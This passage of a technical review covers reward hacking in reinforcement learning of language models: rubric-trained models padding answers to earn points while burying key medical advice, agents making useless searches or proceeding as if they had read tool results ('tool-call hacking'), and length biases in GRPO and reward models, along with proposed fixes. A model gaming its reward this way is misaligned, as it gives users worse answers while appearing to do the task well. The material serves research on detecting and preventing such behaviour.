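Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the rubrics helps explain it. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that presence items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplied by the weights, these changes add about 13 points of reward for presence items and subtract about 0.2 for absence items, so the reward provided almost no incentive to correct the decline.

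The link to length is only a correlation, because the team did not train on rubrics with a different balance of items. For a given question, versions of the model that satisfied more presence items also tended to write longer answers with more factual claims, while absence items showed no such association. A judge that scored long answers higher for some other reason could have produced the same pattern.

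### Whether adding up the points is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets one criterion compensate for another. In the fever example, the long answer loses a point for omitting emergency care and regains it by mentioning light clothing. The two points are worth the same, but the second is much easier to earn.

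The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, again with a judge applying a rubric. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed criteria, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A judge model applied both sets of criteria, and it agreed with physicians nearly as well as the average physician did, with a balanced F1 score of 0.62 against 0.65.

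Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. Given the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

Length was therefore the likely cause, so the team tested it by halving the maximum response length during training. The table compares that change with several others. Every trained model started from the same untrained model and used rubrics for the same questions.

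| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The lower limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, so cutting length is evidently not enough when the reward still favors the wrong content. The test doesn't rule out length as part of the problem, though. Answers had been four times as long as the untrained model's, so the shortened ones were still more than twice as long. An answer of that length can still bury the key advice, which one of the criteria counts against it.

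Changing how the criteria were combined, without changing their wording, helped more. The all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and asking the judge for one overall score after it had read the whole checklist recovered nearly 40%. This is good evidence that additive scoring caused part of the loss in medicine. But even the best of these rewards left about 60% of the loss, so there must be other causes too.

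The result also doesn't refute the explanation based on presence items. The revision tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave negative weight to the few criteria that called for needless tests, but it added no criteria penalizing errors or irrelevant material. A rubric with many such criteria might have done better even if its scores were still summed.

#### Testing the reward before training

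The researchers also measured the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward. A developer can do the same before training. The changes below are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Sum of criteria | All-or-nothing groups | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
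| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning raised each reward by about one point, so differences of that size mean little. Merely mentioning one more item raised the summed reward far more than deleting the key advice lowered it, so an answer could do both and score higher.

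Adding correct material outside the rubric's criteria raised the summed reward by 22.7 points in medicine. Aggregation alone can't explain this gain, which suggests that some of it came from the judge matching new text too loosely to existing criteria, the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Protocol-level rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also proposes a remedy, ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of the task. In a clinical case, these might be ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each group of criteria as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole dimension.

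If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score of dimension $k$ is the product of the $q_i$ in its group $I_k$, and the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

where $\tilde w_k$ is the combined weight of the criteria in the group. In practice the judge reads the rewritten description and gives a single verdict for each dimension.

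In the fever example, items 1, 3 and 7 could form an urgency dimension, items 2, 4, 5 and 6 a home-care dimension, and items 8, 9 and 10 a background dimension. The short answer satisfies only the urgency dimension and scores 0.3. The long answer satisfies only the home-care dimension, because its error voids the background dimension, and scores 0.4. Grouping reduces the long answer's lead from 0.4 to 0.1. If a clause also voids the home-care dimension when the advice could delay emergency care, the long answer's score drops to zero.

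The grouped rubric also gives less reward for isolated additions. Mentioning fluids in the short answer would add 0.1 under the sum but nothing under the grouped rubric unless the answer also covered the other three home-care items. If a model satisfies each of those three independently with probability $p$, satisfying the fourth adds $0.4p^3$ on average, which is 0.05 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.29 when $p$ is 0.9. Completing a dimension can therefore add more reward than it would under the sum, so a dimension full of optional topics would still encourage the model to cover them all.

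ProRubric raised appropriateness over the plain sum by 10.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 16.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Strict grouping may not be essential, since a variant with partial credit for each dimension scored 36.3, and asking for one overall score did about as well in medicine. ProRubric's advantage was not just that it wrote less, because a judge without a rubric preferred its answers in 83% of the medical comparisons with a clear winner when the two trained models answered within the same 2,048-token limit.

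The trained model's answers were also long, averaging 9,800 characters against 3,000 for the untrained model, and its appropriateness score was still 17 points lower than before training. The researchers attribute this to the dimension scores still being added together, which lets the model gain by covering one more dimension. Two judges working without a rubric disagreed about whether the trained model's answers were better than the untrained model's.

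The benefit also depends on what the criteria ask for. In science, many criteria require a specific derivation, so naming an item already earned no credit, but the plain sum still lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, while grouping the original wording or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2. In writing, the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers could not establish why.

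### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, still sum the criteria, but at each training step they remove a random share of the rubric, usually 30% or 50%, and calculate the reward from the rest. They score every answer to the same prompt with the same shortened rubric so that GRPO can compare the answers fairly. The idea is that a model can easily exploit a criterion that earns a reward at every step. For instance, a bulleted summary at the top of each answer may satisfy "well organised" whatever the answer contains.

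The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to measure quality on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score under the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for that model, with later scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

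| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, stopping near the peak without dropout would have scored 67.5, ten points higher than continuing to train with dropout. But early stopping needs a trustworthy outside judge to identify the peak, so dropout may help a developer who can't run one often.

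Dropping one criterion has little effect if another in the rubric nearly duplicates it. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement is removed 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that this further improved the stronger judge's scores at the same dropout rate.

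Dropout leaves the average reward for volume unchanged. If training drops five of the ten items in the fever rubric at random, mentioning fluids earns 0.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages to the same 0.1 as without dropout. The reward becomes less predictable, which may make it harder for the model to learn narrow tricks, but answers that touch on everything still tend to satisfy whichever items remain.

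### A deliberate bonus for searching

Some rewards pay for tool use on purpose. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to search for sources and write research reports. Their reward was

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

A judge supplies the rubric score and most of the citation score, so those parts are learned. A program checks the format and counts the tool calls. With $N$ valid calls to search, browsing and scholarly tools, the last term is

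$$R_{\text{search}} = \min\left(\frac{N}{6},\ 1\right)$$

Each of the first six calls therefore adds about 0.017 to the total reward, whatever it returns, and later calls add nothing. Under this reward, the three-call run in the film example from earlier sections would earn 0.05 from the search term. The padded nine-call run would earn 0.10, half of it from its first three useless calls.

A weight of 0.1 is enough to matter because the rubrics had seven criteria on average, each scored by the judge from 0 to 4. Raising an average criterion by one level adds about 0.018 to the total. An extra search adds almost as much and is much easier to produce.

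The bonus is defensible in this setting. A research report usually needs several sources, and an agent that rarely searches gets few chances to learn that searching helps. The cap also limits the harm, because once every run in a GRPO group makes six calls, they all get the same bonus and it no longer affects training. The bonus would make less sense for an agent that also handles questions it can answer with one lookup.

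The finished agent averaged 68.3 across three research benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu, a similar agent whose training took about 13 times as much computing time. An agent trained with a small, capped search bonus can evidently write good reports. But Zhu and colleagues kept the mix of rewards fixed when they compared ways of writing rubrics, so we can't tell from those comparisons whether the bonus helped.

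The citation score also rewards volume, though less visibly. One part rises with the number of distinct valid citations, up to six, but adds at most 0.016 to the total reward. Another part averages a score over the report's claims, and a sentence that needs no citation, such as a transition or a summary, gets the full score of 1. If ten claims average 0.7, adding five such sentences raises the average to 0.8, even though they add no evidence.

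### Tool calls that do not affect the answer

Counting searches does not measure whether the agent uses what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "tool-call hacking" for when an agent earns a high reward from well-formed calls and correct answers while its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. The paper describes two patterns, in which the agent relies on one tool for nearly everything or reasons as if it had read something useful, whatever its calls returned.

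To show the first pattern, the team retrained an existing search agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. The reward covered only format and answer correctness. The retrained agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser, which opens the pages that search finds. These shares show a narrow choice of tools, but not how many calls the agent made. The reward had no per-call bonus and no judge of the agent's research, so the result isn't evidence that a learned scorer favoured tool use.

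For the second pattern, the researchers replaced the text of some tool results with the single word "content". In the example they give, DeepResearcher continued as though it had found the information it had searched for. They say this behaviour was consistent across questions but don't give a rate.

Their remedy ties each stage of the run to evidence. Every search result carries an identifier, and after each tool call the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it will use. The reward then averages three parts:

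- A program gives +1 to each step whose verdict and citations are valid and consistent, and −1 to any other, and averages these over the run.
- A second test changes the evidence. If the agent called a result helpful, the trainer swaps the cited text for something unrelated and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
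- A judge scores the final answer, at first mainly on whether the cited evidence supports it and later mainly on whether it is correct.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, after fine-tuning it on example runs by GPT-5. A judge scored its accuracy 4.2 to 10.6 points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher's on all seven question-answering benchmarks. Its F1 score, which compares the answer with a reference answer, was 0.6 to 7.6 points higher. When the researchers added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test, the new agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

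The example runs may account for part of the advantage, although fine-tuning on them without reinforcement learning gave much lower scores. Removing the reward for supported answers made training unstable and often caused it to collapse, which suggests that this reward matters.

Proof-of-Use makes tool calls harder to fake but does not limit their number. A useless search earns the full citation point as long as the agent labels it unhelpful. Because the citation score is an average, useless searches can also reduce the effect of a mistake. If the three-call film run has one invalid citation among its three verdicts, its citation score is 0.33. Six more searches, all correctly labelled as unhelpful, raise it to 0.78.

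The reward also discourages answering without tools, because a run with no tool calls gets no credit for citations or for sensitivity to evidence. Even a correct answer then gets at most a third of the maximum reward. This makes sense if the developer wants every answer to rest on retrieved evidence, but it also rewards a needless call when the model could answer correctly without one. If the agent should also avoid useless calls, the reward needs to penalize them.

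## Telling the scorer's effect from the training algorithm's

Runs can grow longer during training even when the scorer has no preference for length. A plain correctness check doesn't discourage padding, the formula that turns rewards into updates may treat long and short runs differently, and harder tasks take more steps. Correcting the reward model may therefore not fix the problem. Most of the evidence on these other causes comes from training with a plain correctness check, where there is no learned scorer to cause the growth.

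### A plain check ignores padding

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, describe the problem for agents that fix software bugs. The usual reward depends only on whether the agent's patch passes all the tests, so, like the plain check in the film example, it neither rewards nor penalizes padding. They argue that this allows "trajectory inflation", in which the agent learns to spend steps on repetitive navigation, speculative edits and repeated checks.

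Indifference to step count doesn't by itself push the agent towards padding, but it lets training favour any habit that helps slightly, however many steps it adds. If ten more test runs raise the chance of a passing patch from 60% to 61%, training favours them because the reward doesn't penalise the extra calls.

The inflation argument is formal, and Han and colleagues did not measure such growth directly. They did train two Qwen3 models from the same starting points with two rewards, one based on the tests alone and one that added a learned rubric score $s$ between 0 and 1. The second reward was

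$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma$ above one half, every passing run scores higher than every failing one, and the rubric ranks runs within each group. The models trained on tests alone used 29,800 and 30,600 tokens per bug. Those trained on both tests and the rubric used about 10% fewer tokens and fixed 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points more of the bugs.

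The learned scorer shortened the runs here, which is unsurprising because its rubrics could include criteria that discouraged repeated checks and favored staying within a step budget. The comparison doesn't show that training on tests alone lengthened them. The smaller model generated 25.9 million tokens before reinforcement learning. If that total covers the benchmark's 500 bugs, the model averaged about 52,000 tokens per bug, and both kinds of training shortened its runs.

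### Dividing by each answer's length

Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the group, so each token's update has a weight of $A_i/T_i$, where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage and $T_i$ its length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a length bias in this division by response length. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a downward push of 0.01, but each token of a 400-token wrong answer gets only 0.0025. (Both figures omit the averaging over the group, which affects them equally.) The policy therefore learns to prefer longer answers among wrong answers, and shorter ones among right answers, where each token of a short answer gets a larger upward push.

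Their fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the improvement in reward slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems. Length still rose along with reward, so dividing by answer length did not explain all of the growth.

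The same flaw can affect other algorithms. Liu and colleagues found the division by answer length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO formula doesn't include it.

#### A disagreement about the mechanism

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer answer also has more tokens to add up. A 100-token answer gets 100 pushes of 0.01 and a 400-token answer gets 400 pushes of 0.0025, so both total 1. Fatemi and colleagues instead emphasise the token that ends the answer. A negative advantage makes that token less likely, so the policy tends to continue past the point where it previously stopped.

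The scorer and the training algorithm could both be making answers longer. When the algorithm divides each answer's loss by its length in tokens, training discourages ending a wrong answer after 100 tokens four times as strongly as ending one after 400.

Fatemi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the scorer could not have favoured length. They used PPO to train a small model on four mathematics problems that it consistently failed, so every answer received the same reward of −0.5. The training loss fell as answers grew longer. Their analysis puts the average loss for an answer of $T$ tokens at roughly

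$$L \propto -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the model's prediction of it, and $\lambda$ controls how far back the reward spreads to earlier tokens. At the common setting of 0.95, an $R$ of −0.5 gives a loss proportional to 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. The $T$ comes from averaging over the answer's length, so this result supports the concern about division even though its authors dispute part of the argument for GRPO.

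Problems that the model always fails have no such effect under GRPO, because advantages are zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance within a training step. It predicts a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates per answer instead of per token. How much the division matters probably depends on the algorithm and on how often the model succeeds.

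### Giving every token the same weight

Another common choice is to average over all the tokens in the group at once. This removes the benefit that long wrong answers get from the division, but gives each answer a total weight proportional to its length. The table compares the methods for two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1, in a group whose answers average 250 tokens.

| Divisor | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 400-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 400-token answer |
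|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's own length | −0.01 | −0.0025 | −1 | −1 |
| Constant of 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Group's average length | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

The last row is equivalent to averaging over all tokens, with the number of answers again left out. Only the comparison within each row matters, because a developer can change the overall scale with the learning rate. A constant divisor also gives the longer answer four times the total weight, so Dr. GRPO replaces one length effect with another. Liu and colleagues consider this weighting correct because it follows from the standard formula for increasing expected reward.

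Averaging over all tokens can still cause trouble when wrong answers are longer than right ones, because the negative updates then outweigh the positive ones. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with averaging within each answer on mathematics problems, keeping everything else unchanged, and found that neither was always better. For Qwen3-1.7B, averaging over all tokens gave a final accuracy of 43.6% and 43.5% on two training sets, against 44.8% and 46.1% for averaging within each answer. The paper's alternative averages over tokens separately for answers with positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each group. It reached 47.0% and 46.4%. These accuracy results do not show which method produces less padding.

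#### When the weighting turns against tool calls

For agents, *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined what this weighting does to tool calls. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve mathematics problems with the help of a code runner, using only the correctness of the final answer as the reward. They defined tool credit as the combined push that training gives to the tokens in tool calls. If run $i$ has $m_i$ such tokens out of $L_i$ written by the model, averaging over all tokens gives

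$$C_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

while giving every run equal weight means averaging $m_iA_i/L_i$ over the runs.

The credit given to tool calls can change sign depending on whether training weights runs or tokens equally. For example, a correct run might have an advantage of +1 and 100 tokens, 50 of them in tool calls, while a wrong run has an advantage of −1 and 400 tokens, 160 of them in tool calls. Equal weight per run gives a tool credit of (0.5 − 0.4)/2, or +0.05. Equal weight per token gives (50 − 160)/500, or −0.22, so training discourages the sampled tool calls overall.

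This happened in 368 of the 500 training batches, or 73.6%. Weighting every token equally, instead of every run, raised the share of batches with negative tool credit from 8.2% to 80.8%. Both figures come from the same runs, so they show how the weighting changed the training signal, but not how training with the other weighting would have turned out.

The agent kept using its tools, in 67.8% of runs during the first 200 steps and 72.1% afterwards, but the share of calls that executed successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%. Accuracy peaked at 39.0% and ended at 26.6%, below the 35% of a model trained without tools.

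The average number of calls still rose because wrong runs went from 1.13 calls to 2.03, while correct runs barely changed, from 1.13 to 1.16. Retries probably explain the increase in wrong runs. At the end of training, the agent made another call after 89.4% of failed first calls, compared with 11.9% of successful ones. A developer watching only the overall average might have concluded that the reward favoured tool use, when the training signal mostly discouraged it.

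### Harder tasks take more steps

The average run also gets longer if the tasks get harder. If easy tasks take 10 steps and hard ones 40, moving from an even mix to 80% hard tasks raises the average from 25 to 34, even if the agent doesn't change. This can happen when a developer removes tasks that the agent has mastered.

Task difficulty also distorts comparisons between successful and failed runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bugs. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but every agent also took more steps on harder bugs. When runs on the same bug were compared, the pattern reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

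That doesn't prove that extra steps help, because the runs on each bug came from different agents, and the better agents may simply have been more thorough. *Re²* (2026) avoids this by sampling 128 answers from a model to each mathematics problem, and found that longer answers were less accurate even among answers to the same problem, possibly because a bad start leads to a long and usually futile attempt at recovery. The relation between length and success evidently depends on the kind of task, so a developer has to measure it for the agent in question.

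### Finding the cause

The easiest test is to run saved versions of the agent from different points in training on the same tasks, with the same tools and step limits, and compare lengths task by task. If the growth in length disappears, the training tasks had become harder and there may be nothing to correct. If it remains, training has changed the agent's behaviour.

Next, the developer can repeat the training with a correctness check in place of the learned reward, keeping the starting model, tasks and algorithm the same. This requires tasks with answers a program can check, and the result may not carry over to open-ended work. If runs get longer only with the learned reward, that reward is probably responsible, either because the scorer favours extra activity or because the code adds up its step scores. If they get just as long with the check, a biased scorer isn't needed to explain the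 increase.

A smaller increase is harder to interpret, because only the learned scorer keeps training the agent on tasks it has already mastered. The developer should therefore compare versions with similar accuracy as well as versions trained for the same number of steps.

The third test is to normalise by a constant instead of by each run's length. If growth stops, dividing by length was at least partly responsible. If growth continues under both rewards, it is more likely that the extra steps help or that the reward doesn't discourage them. If tool calls fail more often after the change, the reason may be the greater weight on long wrong runs, and the developer should check the sign of the tool credit.

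This test should change only the length divisor. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that magnifies small differences in learned scores. Adopting the whole method could therefore shorten the agent's runs by weakening the effect of a scorer's bias, and the developer would wrongly blame the length division. Testing each reward with each divisor takes four training runs, but it also shows whether the scorer and the length division reinforce each other.

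At each stage, the developer should compare length separately for successes and for failures. Newly solved tasks tend to be harder, so the comparison of successes should use only tasks that the agent solved both before and after training.

| What changed on the fixed tasks | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Successes grew, but only with the learned reward | The scorer or the way the code combines its scores favours volume |
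| Successes also grew with a correctness check | The extra steps help, or they are padding that the check ignores |
| Failures grew and successes did not | The length division favours long failures, or the agent is retrying after errors |
| Neither grew, but the overall average did | The agent fails more often, and its failures are longer than its successes |

If successful runs got longer when the reward was a correctness check, the deletion check described earlier can show whether the extra calls are padding. An effort penalty makes sense if the calls are padding, but it could reduce accuracy if they were helping. If only failed runs got longer and a constant divisor doesn't shorten them, the next step is to examine how often tool calls fail and what the agent does afterwards. Fixing a broken tool or an unclear error message may then shorten failed runs more than any change to the reward.

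## Correcting a reward model for length

A developer who has traced extra length to a learned scorer can correct for it in the preference pairs, the reward model, its scores, or the objective that trains the policy. Researchers built the corrections below for single answers. Unless noted otherwise, the scorer is a reward model trained on preferences.

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ for each unit of length:

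$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$$

Deducting a fixed amount $\alpha$ per character assumes that the bias grows at the same rate at every length. Reward models also score on different scales, so a value of $\alpha$ that suits one may be useless for another. When Huang and colleagues deducted 0.001 per character from the scores of eight reward models with strong length bias, one of them, Eurus-RM-7B, remained just as easy to sway with verbose answers.

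### Training pairs that separate content from length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) corrects the data. Suppose a reward model prefers a 300-token answer A to a 150-token answer B. A language model rewrites A at B's length without changing its meaning, producing A′. If the reward model prefers B to A′, length probably decided the first choice.

Kim and colleagues made about nine such rewrites per pair and measured how often the preference flipped:

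$$F(A,B) = \frac{\text{flipped preferences}}{\text{all comparisons with rewritten answers}}$$

The team started with pairs whose preferred answer was clearly longer. Of the 49,861 pairs they tested, 47% had $F$ above one half, and for these they added two kinds of training pair. In the first, B is preferred to A′, so the reward model learns not to credit A for its length. In the second, A is preferred to A″, an answer of the same length that the language model made worse, for instance by removing details or changing facts.

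The method assumes that a rewrite can change an answer's length without changing its content, and a classifier filtered out rewrites that failed this test. It also assumes that a preference between two answers of equal length reflects their content. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the label "B beats A′" comes from a reward model, and the original annotation favored A. If the shorter version lost something useful, the reward model being trained learns the wrong preference.

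The team tested both reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which the preferred answer was much shorter. The original model chose that answer 25% of the time, and the retrained one 49%. Retraining therefore removed the preference for length, but the model did no better than chance on these pairs. On the first version of RewardBench, its accuracy was about 50% both before and after retraining.

A policy trained on the corrected reward model still did much better than one trained on the original. Its length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was 37.2%, up from 19.0%, and its answers were 45% shorter. The reward model was so close to chance that the gain probably didn't come from better judgment of content, and removing the pressure to write more may have been enough to produce it.

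### Separating length inside the reward model

#### Two heads

A reward model normally ends in one small output layer, or head. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses two heads that take the same internal features as input. Both help predict the preferences during training, but one specialises in length. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other, the quality head.

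Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use a similar split and write its length objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}} = \big|\rho(q, \mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(l, \mathrm{len})$$

where $q$ and $l$ are the outputs of the quality and length heads and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. Minimising this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward zero and the length head's toward one. A further term discourages the two heads from using the same features.

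Chen and colleagues expected language-model judges to favor long answers, so they trained policies under many settings and plotted each one's score against its average length rather than relying on a single win rate. At the same length, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the latter had a larger tuning budget and used length penalties and capped rewards. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model also kept answers short but lowered their scores.

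ODIN treats any correlation between quality and length as a fault. It also measures only straight-line relations, so it can miss a curved one.

#### Fitting the shape of the bias

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* deals with the second problem. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. They then train a small network $f$ to predict its scores from the answer's length alone. The network has no other input, so it can learn only the part of the score that length predicts. Finally, they continue training the reward model with

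$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r, f(\mathrm{len})\big)\big|$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalises agreement between the score and the fitted curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight training steps so that the curve stays current as the reward model changes. CoLD's bias estimator serves a similar purpose for individual reasoning steps.

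In the fitted curve, scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200, with no clear relation beyond that. A fixed deduction per token therefore corrects for length poorly. For example, if the length bonus is 1.0 at 100 tokens and 1.2 at 400, deducting 0.01 per token exactly cancels the bonus for the shorter answer but takes 4.0 from the longer one, leaving it with a net penalty of 2.8.

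The table shows how often three reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred answer.

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where the longer answer won | Pairs where the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| Bias fitting | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

Bias fitting nearly closed the gap between the last two columns, while ODIN barely changed it. The small drop in overall accuracy may not be a real loss, since the longer answer was preferred in 58% of the test pairs and a bias toward length can therefore inflate accuracy.

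In best-of-8 selection, bias fitting raised the length-controlled win rate against the starting model from 70.3% with the ordinary reward model to 72.8%, and shortened the average chosen answer from 170 tokens to 146. ODIN chose even shorter answers, averaging 123 tokens, but its win rate was 71.6%, lower than with bias fitting.

#### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first replaced every prompt in a preference dataset with the words "empty prompt" and had six reward models choose between the same answers. The models still picked the human-preferred answer 58% to 65% of the time, about as often as with the real prompts. The preferred answer was the longer one in 59.8% of the pairs, so a model could do about this well by always picking the longer answer.

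Their remedy scores one answer under two prompts. Suppose the preferred answer has 180 words. Adding "in 100 words or less" to the prompt $x$ gives a prompt $x_1$ that the answer violates, so it should score lower under $x_1$ than under $x$. If the rejected answer has 90 words, adding "in 150 words or less" gives a prompt $x_2$ that it satisfies, so it should score higher under $x_2$. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

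$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x_1,y_w)\big) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Under the original prompt, training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, as usual. But each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so a bonus that depends only on the answer's length cancels out and the model has no reason to learn it. A bonus for clear writing cancels out in the same way, which is a cost of the method.

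Cai and colleagues hypothesize that a reward model that treats length as something a prompt can ask for will stop treating it as a general sign of quality. They report better judgments of quality and better adherence to length instructions. A simpler approach, adding length instructions to ordinary preference pairs, taught the reward models to check length but worsened their judgments of quality.

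### Calibrating the scores after training

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its output. From each score they subtract the average score $\bar r$ of answers of about the same length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \bar r\big(\mathrm{len}(y)\big)$$

Suppose answers of 200 and 400 tokens score 1.0 and 1.4, so the longer one wins. If answers near 200 tokens average 0.9 and answers near 400 average 1.5, the corrected scores are

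$$1.0 - 0.9 = 0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.4 - 1.5 = -0.1$$

and the order reverses. The short answer is slightly better than is typical for its length, and the long one is slightly worse.

A developer has to decide which answers are close enough in length to average together. A narrow range may contain too few answers for a stable average, while a wide one mixes answers with different amounts of bias. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer local regression, which fits a line around each length and gives more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers. This works if the data cover the range of lengths well and the bias changes gradually with length. It also relies on the earlier assumption that answers of different lengths are equally good on average.

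The method needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the best version raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. Local regression cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. It reversed few preferences in models that had little length bias, which helps when the developer isn't sure how biased a model is.

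Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to build training data. For each of about 60,000 prompts they took five answers, picked the best and the worst by score, and trained a policy on those pairs. With one of the two reward models they tried, Llama-3-8B produced these results on AlpacaEval:

| Scores used to pick the pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
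| No further training | 23.9% | 1,967 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 |
| Fixed deduction per character | 50.0% | 1,989 |
| Local regression | 51.4% | 1,867 |

The fixed deduction achieved most of the gain here, though its advantage over the original scores was smaller with Gemma 2, another open model. Local regression had the highest win rate in all four combinations of policy and reward model, beating the original scores by 7 to 10 points.

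In this experiment the reward model scored the answers once, before training, so the policy could not find weaknesses in the corrected score during training. Calibration failed in some later re-tests that allowed this.

### Length terms in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind the policies in the last table, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the policy itself as the scorer. An answer's implicit reward is

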